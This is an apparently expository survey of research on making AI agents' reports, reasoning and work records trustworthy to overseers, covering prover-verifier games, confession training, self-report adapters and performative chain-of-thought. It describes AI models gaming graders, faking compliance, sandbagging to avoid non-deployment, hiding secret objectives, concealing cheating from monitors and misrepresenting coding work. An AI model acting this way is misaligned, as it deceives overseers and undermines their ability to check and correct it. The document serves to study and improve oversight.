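Zhang and colleagues found evidence that language agents are poor at estimating how useful their questions are. They adapted Dong and colleagues' method for customer service and shopping agents, and compared the agents' estimates with ratings from a separate language model whose judgements agreed well with people's. Among the questions the agents had approved, the rank correlation between estimates and ratings was 0.00. In a follow-up with a fixed limit on questions, agents that used these estimates scored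 4.5 points lower on their tasks, out of 100, than agents that chose questions without them. Zhang and colleagues don't treat these results as a test of the original method, because their adapted version measured how much an answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty, not how much it would improve the result.

An agent's mistakes may also favour the agent. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models of the time write fixes for 100 software problems, then asked the same models how likely the fixes were to work. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% on average, but only 22% of its fixes worked. The other two models were also far too confident.

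Suppose an agent with Gemini's figures could write a three-minute report that would let its overseer catch half of its failures, saving her ten minutes for each one caught. The agent thinks it fails 23% of the time, so it expects the report to save 1.15 minutes on average and doesn't write it. It actually fails 78% of the time, so the report would have saved an average of 3.9 minutes.

An overconfident agent reports too few possible failures. The same agent could also report too many successes if it was trained on the evaluator's approval, a problem Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

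### Fixed rules, caps and weights

An overseer could avoid this problem by requiring a report before every deletion and after every completed stage, even when the agent thinks one is unnecessary. She would read some useless reports, but the agent could no longer skip one because it was overconfident.

Requiring agents to report their progress doesn't ensure that the reports are accurate. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) told customer-service agents to end every message with a label for the stage the task had reached. Of the 11 models that completed the full set of telecom tasks, four included the label about 10% of the time or less. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 usually included it. Their labels were correct at least 87% of the time before they started making changes and after they finished, but less than 12% of the time in between. When the researchers disregarded a formatting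 fault, GPT-6 Astra's labels were always correct in the middle of a task but only 48% correct at the end, when it kept reporting finished tasks as unfinished.

A cap on the extra cost leaves the agent some choice but limits the damage from a bad estimate. Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region sets such a cap for movement, and *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes a search for the most explicable plan within a given cost.

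Zhang and colleagues tested caps on the number of questions an agent could ask simulated users. With a limit of one to three questions, the burden on the user's attention fell by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. But agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score, and the caps preserved only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking questions. Merely telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by 16%.

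The best cap depended on the agent. The three models that gained the most from their questions did best with a cap of two or three, and the other five with a cap of one. The best cap also depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a user is better off with a cap if she would give up more than about two points of the task score to avoid one clear, useful question. The agent can't know in advance how much she would give up, which is a good reason to let her set the weight herself.

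Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning $\alpha$ from each person's behaviour. The people in their study seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined than the other to request explanations, so an average setting might suit neither. Developers of coding agents have the same difficulty. In a 2026 Hacker News discussion of how much Anthropic's Claude Code should display, a member of its team who posts as bcherny said they wanted defaults that suit most users and plenty of room to customise. One user replied that seeing which files the agent was reading had often helped them decide when to interrupt and give it more context.

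If an overseer turns the reports off because they seem unnecessary, she won't see the errors they would have prevented. She could check whether this was the right choice by having the agent write full reports on a random sample of tasks and counting how often a report changes her decision.

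## Training language models to give checkable answers and honest reports

An overseer can require an agent to report after every task, but she gains little if she can't check the report or the agent wrote it to please her. Developers have tried to address both problems when training language models. Some reward a model for answers that a reader can check. Others reward it for reporting honestly on its answer. Like a robot's separate signal, this report doesn't change how the task is done.

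### A prover, a verifier and a liar

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites Dragan's work on robot motion but uses "legibility" differently. In this paper, a model's solution is legible if a reader can tell whether it is right, regardless of how the model actually arrived at it, so a legible solution needn't reveal what the model believes.

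Researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from heavily trained models as when judging those from less trained ones.

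To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues had a second model check them. This *verifier* used roughly a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training that the solution-writing model, the *prover*, had used. They wanted the pair to have two properties:

- *Completeness*: the prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

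If $\pi(x)$ is the prover's solution to problem $x$, and $v$ is the verifier's score from 0 to 1, then for every problem

$$\text{correct}(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{correct}(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$$

where $\pi'$ is any prover of the same kind. A verifier that accepts everything fails on soundness, and one that rejects everything is sound but useless. Real models can only approximate either property.

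In each round of training, the prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns reward for convincing the verifier, but only with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. For the next round, a fresh verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions from all the earlier rounds. It learns to reject the tricks that worked on earlier verifiers, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

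The size of the verifier seemed to matter. When it was ten times smaller, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, it never became harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they say poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures.

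They then asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. Although the training used no human judgements, making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check.

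### Errors that became harder to spot

The sneaky prover also improved. In one problem from OpenAI's summary, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya. The father is therefore 45. After one round of training, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36, an error a reader can easily catch. After three rounds, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, and then correctly calculated from that wrong age that her father was 75. To catch this, a reader has to compare each step with the wording of the problem.

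Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The worst portion of each solution stayed bad, but the average rating rose from round to round, so the errors were increasingly surrounded by sound work. People also got worse at judging these solutions.

That last result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers. Practice should have made them better, so fatigue is the likelier problem, but it can't explain why GPT-4's ratings show the same trend.

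The helpful and sneaky provers are a single model with different instructions, so a developer who uses this method ends up with a model that has practised writing convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that skill to train other models to criticise solutions. An overseer would also want to know that nothing in ordinary use could cause the model to write such wrong solutions.

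Completeness and soundness come from computer science, where the verifier is an algorithm. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes this algorithm carries out every check exactly. A person with 45 seconds may skip the step that contains the flaw, so a solution that is safe for a program to accept may still fool her.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, their method improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026) give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

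A drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% can cancel out the benefit of clearer solutions. Suppose an overseer accepts every correct solution and catches half of the 80% model's errors. The 60% model writes more clearly, so she catches four fifths of its errors. Out of 100 problems, she accepts 80 correct and 10 incorrect solutions from the first model, and 60 correct and 8 incorrect ones from the second. About 11% of what she accepts from the first model is wrong, and about 12% from the second. If the clearer model were also 80% accurate, she would accept only 4 incorrect solutions, and about 5% of her accepted solutions would be wrong.

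Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was partly avoidable, because their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. They also feared that putting pressure on the reasoning itself could teach a model to hide its intentions, which this approach would avoid.

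### Leaving the solver alone

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a *solver* to give correct answers, then kept it fixed. A *translator* rewrites the solver's work for a small verifier and is penalised if it changes the final answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version tries to get incorrect answers past the verifier. They show this version the correct answer so that it can give a different one.

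They also changed the definition of completeness to require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions, not that the prover always be correct. A model can then be perfectly checkable even if it gets some problems wrong, which makes completeness a more realistic aim.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
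| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But a translator that copied the solver's work word for word would have done just as well on this measure. The table shows that translation needn't reduce accuracy. Whether it makes solutions easier to check is a harder question, and Kim and Lee didn't test it with people. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

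The comparison with the ordinary game is also less clear than it looks. In Kim and Lee's experiments, that game preserved only about a quarter of the solver's improvement, compared with half in the original work. They used much smaller models, and they acknowledge that their ordinary prover may have done worse because it could not reason before writing its proof.

A translator's job is also awkward when the solver is wrong, because in the theoretical version of the game the translator must make the incorrect answer as convincing as possible, exactly like its sneaky counterpart. In Kim and Lee's practical version, the penalty for translating a wrong answer grows as the translation becomes more convincing. But translations that are less convincing than average get an even larger penalty, so the translator never gains by letting the solver's mistake show.

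A "faithful" translation also doesn't have to follow the solver's reasoning, because only the final answer has to match. If the solver made a lucky guess, the translator could supply a sound proof that the solver never found. That is fine for a maths problem, where the reader only needs to know whether the answer is right, but it would be useless in a report on whether an agent had followed its instructions, because the reader wants to know what the agent did.

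### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model's honesty separately from its work. After the model answers the user, a system message prompts it to write a *confession*, which lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

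In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model fails to do this, but writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make it look as if it had succeeded. In its confession, it marks the instruction as not met and explains that it tried to alternate the counts and failed.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If a model misbehaved in a fifth of cases, 4.4% would mean it left 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed.

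In a further experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge, which was bad at counting words, to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing how hard it is to lie and to tell the truth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating is then more likely to earn reward for the main answer. In the confession, a lie might again fool the judge half the time. But a model that cheated deliberately can show how it did so, and the judge only has to check that claim. If the judge accepts the honest confession more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

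The argument depends on the model having something it can show, so it is strongest for deliberate cheating and weakest for mistakes the model hasn't noticed. The failures fit this pattern, since almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or errors the model didn't realise it had made.

### When honesty pays better than bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a similar comparison in which a lie always gets paid. A model reads a short program and says whether it is correct or buggy. It can prove that a program is buggy by giving an input on which it fails, but no test can prove that a program is correct. The reward therefore pays $b$ for the answer "correct", whether or not it is true, and $r$ for "buggy" with an input that works. If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, honesty about buggy programs should survive training when

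$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of the models found a working input 73.5% of the time before this training. By the formula, the reward for a proven bug must be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unproven "correct".

No training run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing almost all the time, although in runs just above it the model started to bluff more before it recovered. Some runs slightly below the threshold also avoided this outcome, because the model got better at proving its honest answers during training.

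Rewarding proven bugs too much causes the opposite problem. When $pr/b$ was 3, which for this model means rewarding a bug about four times as much, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. When it was 2, neither did this noticeably more than before.

Confessions may have the same difficulty. A judge can often confirm an admission of cheating, but it may be unable to rule out cheating when the model claims to have followed every instruction. A developer could compensate by rewarding admissions more, but if the reward were too large, the model would start to admit things it hadn't done.

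Bottman and Oblomkov also studied the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff on a logic task. Before the training, they had fitted a simple classifier to read the correct verdict from this activity. The classifier still worked afterwards, even though the model no longer gave that verdict. In this case the model still had the information, but training on the reward had led it to report something else.

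### Did the training make the model more honest?

Rewarding confessions separately removes one reason to lie, but it is harder to tell whether the model was lying before training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved. When it had, the trained model said less often that it was unsure and more often that it had failed to meet an objective.

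That improvement is useful to an overseer, but it could come from a more thorough search for faults rather than greater honesty. OpenAI's tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its main answer, but not necessarily to lie in the confession. A better test of honesty would start with a model that lies when asked what it did.

On one test, confessions seemed to get worse. The researchers told the model that they wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't say that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the omitted reason is what an overseer would most want to know, because a model that can't do the problems needs a very different response from one that is hiding its ability.

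The fixed format adds to this problem. A model may confess honestly to everything the form covers but leave out something nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues accept this and recommend using confessions alongside the model's visible reasoning, which isn't limited to a set list of questions.

### Practice at admitting mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) started with a model that lied. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a secret one, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they were far more expensive, and told it not to reveal the secret. When they asked it directly whether it had a hidden objective, it always said no.

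They then trained the model on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted this when asked, and in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it. None of the conversations mentioned hidden objectives. Afterwards, the model admitted to its hidden objective almost every time, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. When asked follow-up questions, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, whereas the original model had revealed none.

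Li and colleagues found that the training worked only under certain conditions. When the wrong answers were already in the conversation and the model learned only to admit them, it revealed no details of its secret objective in any of the four tasks. Apparently, the model had to learn to make the errors itself before learning to admit them could generalize.

Another version used difficult questions that the model consistently and confidently got wrong. When the model learned to say what was true about its answers, most of the effect on its honesty disappeared. When it learned to say what it believed about them, even though this was false, much of the effect came back. This matters for training models to report on themselves, because a grader that checks reports against the facts can teach a model to contradict what it believes.

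The model may have confessed partly because training made it less obedient. It had been told to keep its objective secret, so it could confess only by disobeying. On a separate test where system and user instructions conflicted, the trained model followed the system's instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's practice at giving false answers. They think the drop in obedience probably contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause.

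The trained model also pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave, so that the admission would come in time to be useful. In 15 kinds of environment not used in training, this cut GPT-4.1's rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

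### Keeping the reporter separate

Training a model to confess may affect its other work, as the fall in obedience suggests. Li and colleagues therefore also left the working model unchanged and had the trained copy answer questions about that model's transcripts. The copy was only slightly worse at detecting a secret objective, but it recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story.

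*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a similar separation within one model. The honest reporter is a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which developers switch off while the model does its task. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does the task, whereas training a model to confess could, because it changes the weights that the model uses for everything else.

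The separation doesn't help with behaviour that a model can't easily describe. Fine-tuning can teach a model to add a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes and behave normally otherwise. The model may not mention this when asked whether it does anything unusual, even if nobody has rewarded it for silence. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses this with a single adapter trained on many models to describe their known behaviours.

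In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested that general adapter on seven hidden behaviours. It described some of them correctly every time and others never. When it failed, more than 95% of its answers described a wrong behaviour. An overseer who didn't already know the truth couldn't tell these reports from the correct ones.

They instead train a new adapter for each model. They measure how the model's internal activity on its own fine-tuning data differs from its activity on ordinary text, and treat the difference as a representation of what the model learned. The adapter keeps that representation active while the model answers general questions about itself. This alone can make the model perform the behaviour, for example by answering in French instead of saying that it sometimes switches to French, so they add a training term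 that keeps the answers in plain English.

The method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It also predicted harmful behaviour well beyond what the fine-tuning data contained, which suggests that it wasn't merely summarising the data. But an auditor needs that data and access to the model's internals, and has to train a new adapter every time. She also needs another way to confirm the adapter's reports, because about half of the false ones remain.

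All of these methods are hard to evaluate because researchers usually test them on models they have deliberately altered. According to *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving, many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models had learned to answer trivia questions wrongly, for example by naming Paris as the capital of Latvia. If such training changed a model's beliefs, its denial that it lies is mistaken rather than deceptive, and training it to be more honest wouldn't help.

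### What happens after the confession

Confessions also leave the reward for cheating in place. As Barak and colleagues put it, a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it earned by misbehaving. A developer will want to penalise the misbehaviour that confessions reveal, but doing so gives the model a reason to stop confessing.

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) models how penalties affect an agent that can cheat openly or secretly. Suppose, for illustration, that success earns a reward of 1, cheating lowers the payoff by 0.05, and hiding it lowers the payoff by another 0.05. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and caught cheating earns no reward. The average payoff is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.60 for concealed cheating. Honest effort earns nothing on a task that can't be solved, so training on such a task favours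 concealment.

The developer can instead use a confession to fix the flaw that made cheating possible. In Hochberg's model, removing the reward for all cheating, detected or not, never makes concealment the better choice. She can also reward the agent for reporting that a task can't be solved. In the example, such a report has to be worth more than 0.60. But if the reward is 0.80 and honest work on a solvable task is worth 0.70 after effort, the agent will report solvable tasks as impossible. Checking a quarter of the reports and giving no reward for those found to be false lowers the value of a false report to 0.60, which makes honest work the better choice again.

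According to Hochberg, OpenAI is expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Its newer models seem to report more honestly. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on tasks chosen to provoke misrepresentation, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Sol also failed to mention that a search tool wasn't working about ten times as often. OpenAI changed many parts of the training between the two models, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from rewarding honest reports.

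## What the reasoning and work records of language agents tell supervisors

The visible reasoning that a language model writes before its answer may contain information that a confession leaves out. But it helps an overseer only if it matches what the model knows, and the model writes it mainly to get the answer right.

A language model can use the words it has already written to work out what comes next, so writing down the steps of a long calculation helps it calculate. To that extent the text is work, like the plain reaching in a robot arm's movement. But if the model would give the same answer after stopping halfway, the second half does nothing for the task and can only help by informing a reader. Only this part can be an informing action, and it fails as one if it tells the reader nothing true or useful. To find out where the work ends, researchers need to know what the model would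 have answered at each point.

### Easy questions and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. At many points in each piece of reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. A *probe*, a small trained classifier, predicted it from the model's internal activity. For a *forced answer*, the model had to choose immediately. A *monitor*, another language model, read the text so far and either named the answer the model had settled on or replied that it couldn't tell. When the probe and the forced answer predict the final answer well before the monitor does, the model has settled on an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. The paper calls such reasoning *performative*.

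On questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. A difference of zero means that the text reveals the answer as fast as the model works it out. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on the recall questions and 0.01 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.44 and 0.23, so a good deal of its reasoning was performative even on hard questions.

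One recall question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order." The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

Which questions are easy depends on the model. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 settled on answers to the same recall questions later in their reasoning, and the smallest mostly did so in the second half. More questions are easy for stronger models, so more of their reasoning may be display, written after they have settled on an answer. This may apply to the leading models of late 2026, which are stronger than the models in these studies.

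The comparison with the monitor is a little unfair to the models, because someone who suspects that the answer is B may check A, C and D before writing "B", and this measure would count that as performing too. Stopping the reasoning early gives better evidence. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on recall questions and wrote 68% less.

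### What a change of mind reveals

A reader might look for passages where the model seems to doubt itself. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark each step at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. The monitor marked 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% of the steps in the others. If the model were only acting out its doubts, the two rates would presumably be the same, so the researchers conclude that most changes of mind are genuine.

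In one example, the model was asked what a command would print in Python 3. It became about 90% confident of an answer that fits Python 2. It then noticed the difference between the versions, and its text and the probe's prediction changed at around the same point.

Still, a ratio of about two to one is weak evidence about any single passage. If both kinds of response were equally long, responses in which the model was sure throughout would account for 41% of all steps and 24% of the steps with an apparent change of mind. An overseer who reads "wait, let me reconsider" should therefore think it only somewhat more likely that the model is unsure.

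She also can't tell when the doubt arose. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches. This pattern disappeared on the hard questions. With GPT-OSS, the change in the text seemed to come first. The results also depended heavily on how many steps the researchers looked at, and they conclude that there is no consistent relationship in time between the two changes.

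### Early decisions

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On average, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases. After its last change, it wrote another 760 tokens, or roughly 570 words.

The average hides large differences between tasks. The table ignores brief changes that the model soon reversed.

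| What Qwen3-4B had to do | Kept the answer it would have given without reasoning |
|---|---|
| Choose a tool | 99% |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 67% |
| Write a search query | 63% |
| Solve a maths problem | 24% |

The figure for tools is the most relevant to an overseer of software agents, because these agents act by choosing tools. When she reads an agent's deliberation about whether to search the web or open a file, the model would almost always have made the same choice without it. The right tool may have been obvious in these tests, and results for harder choices might be closer to those for the maths problems.

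Even on much harder questions, Datta and colleagues found that the models wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning after the last change of answer. That later reasoning could still have had a purpose, because we know only in hindsight which change was the last. Someone who proofreads a letter and finds no mistakes still had a reason to look. When the researchers used a probe to stop Qwen3-4B early, they could save about 500 tokens per question with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. Most of the late text was therefore unnecessary, though an overseer of important work might want to keep the checking that prevents those few errors.

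Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine open-weight models step by step. They treated a model as committed once its internal state gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 62% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal measure had stopped changing while the model kept writing.

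The 62% is a rough figure, partly because a model counts as having reached the correct answer in the text even if it only lists that answer among several candidates. On one knowledge test, agreement was about 90% for four of the nine models and 25% or less for the other five. This gap looks more like a quirk of the measurement than a real difference between models.

Their experiments with edited text are more convincing. When Li and colleagues replaced the steps where the internal measure had stopped moving, the models' accuracy hardly changed, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. The steps where the measure had stopped moving looked like ordinary reasoning, and language models that read only the text mostly failed to recognise them.

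*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes another way to test whether a step matters. Researchers have the model finish its reasoning 50 times from each step and count how often it reaches the same final answer. A step is consequential if it changes how often the model reaches that answer, however important the step looks. When a small reasoning model got maths problems wrong, several kinds of step made the wrong answer more likely, although the step that stated the answer had the most influence. An overseer may therefore be unable to find a single line where the reasoning failed.

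### Reasoning that does its work but can't be read

Some visible reasoning is genuine. On Boppana and colleagues' hard questions and Datta and colleagues' maths problems, the models were often still working out the answer as they wrote.

But text that helps the model may still not help a reader. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study *language drift*, in which a model's reasoning moves away from ordinary language. A small model that had trained on school maths, for instance, confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

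$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's probabilities for each combination of reasoning and answer differ from people's. It is zero if the probabilities are identical.

Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model to imitate fixed examples puts an upper limit on drift, while training it only to reach correct answers does not. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward the model can achieve. Their definition of drift counts the answers as well as the reasoning, so this second result does not show that readable reasoning must make a model less accurate. Suppose people get a question right half the time, and a model that reasons in exactly their words gets it right 99% of the time. Its drift is about 1.6,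 although every sentence is readable. Sullivan and Koller accept that drift can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that if human reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer and the model follows the same reasoning with a right one, the model's words no longer mean what they meant to people.

The practical evidence is more worrying for overseers than the proof. Sullivan and Koller cite a study in which removing unreadable passages from models' reasoning considerably lowered their performance. Such passages are the opposite of performative reasoning, because they help the model do its task but a human reader learns nothing from them. Drift also appeared mainly when a model was learning tasks it couldn't do before, which is when an overseer would most like to follow its reasoning. Models trained separately from the same starting model developed different habits of language, so another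 model may not be able to read the text for the overseer either.

### What an agent believes and what it does

A language agent acts repeatedly, and an overseer wants to predict its next action as well as its next answer. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the model gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model saw the whole maze and wrote out its reasoning.

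The probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average, then typically stayed the same from about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the model committed to a move in writing. The preferred move had almost always settled before that, typically 523 tokens earlier.

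Reasoning that no longer changes the decision in practice can still change it if someone tampers with the text. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of its reasoning from a different position in the maze, it mostly chose the move that fitted the borrowed reasoning. They also added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the model's preference when it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and did so 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed it in about 10% of cases.

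To compare beliefs with actions, the researchers estimated where the model thought it was from its internal activity, and what it wanted from its past moves. They then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best move given its beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[g(a')\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the move the agent made, $g$ is the value it seems to place on the result of a move, and the averages run over the situations it considers possible. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that a door is open. Going through is worth 10 if the door is open and nothing if it isn't, and fetching a key is worth 4. Going through is worth 8 on average, so an agent that fetches the key has a gap of 4.

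In the maze, reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27. But the estimate of the model's preferences was poor. It correctly predicted 45% of new moves made after reasoning and 29% of those made without it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Part of the gap, especially without reasoning, may come from errors in that estimate rather than from the agent.

The results from asking the model directly are easier to interpret. When its preferred move changed, the accuracy of its answers about its surroundings changed in only 2% of cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six of its answers remained correct. In three examples that Okcu and colleagues give, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then walked into the wall. They asked these questions outside the run in which the model chose its move, so its answers show what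 it could work out when asked, not necessarily what it used when choosing.

Liu and colleagues' assistive arm shows which object it has inferred by moving toward it, so it can't show its understanding separately from acting on it. Because a language agent can do the two separately, an overseer who has confirmed that it understands the situation still has to check what it does.

### Plans, updates and descriptions of code

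A software agent also leaves a record of its work, such as plans, progress updates, logs, citations and descriptions of what it changed. Some of these also help the agent, such as a plan it follows or a log it rereads later. But a progress update or a description of finished work is useful only to someone else.

A coding agent proposes a change to a project by submitting a *pull request*, which contains the new code and a description of it. The project's maintainers then decide whether to accept the change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines agent-written descriptions that don't match the code. It cites earlier research that found an association between a description's quality and its pull request's chance of acceptance. An agent trained on acceptance could therefore gain by improving only the description, which is the kind of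 incentive Lang and colleagues' theory describes.

Suppose a description lists three changes. If the code contains only two of them, a reviewer who checks the list against the code will find that one is missing. If the code contains all three and a fourth that the description doesn't mention, she can check the whole list without noticing the fourth. She is safer starting from the code and looking for each change in the description. She has nothing similar to compare with a model's visible reasoning unless she can inspect its internal activity.

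A progress update is harder to check because the work isn't finished. In Wang, Wang and Wu's tests, GPT-6 Astra often reported finished tasks as unfinished. Updates can also lag behind decisions. In the maze study, the agent settled on its move long before it wrote the move down. This delay is usually harmless, because an overseer needs the information before the agent acts, and in the maze the agent had not yet moved. The delay would matter if she wanted to influence the choice while the agent was still undecided.

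### Evidence links that lowered trust

Even an accurate record is useful only if people act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that divides an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims. It links each claim to evidence in the papers, marks unsupported claims, and lists relevant claims the AI left out. The paper compares this interface with ordinary citations, where clicking a sentence shows the source passage.

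The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each used one interface to improve an AI-written summary of four papers on Mars exploration, and the other to improve an AI-written defence of one of the papers. They could question the AI about the papers as they worked. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

$$\text{Reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{length of the longer version}}$$

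A person who replaces 30 words of a 100-word draft has a reliance of 0.70. The calculation leaves out common words such as "the".

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text (out of 7) | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Usability | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. People trusted the AI less but kept just as much of what it had written.

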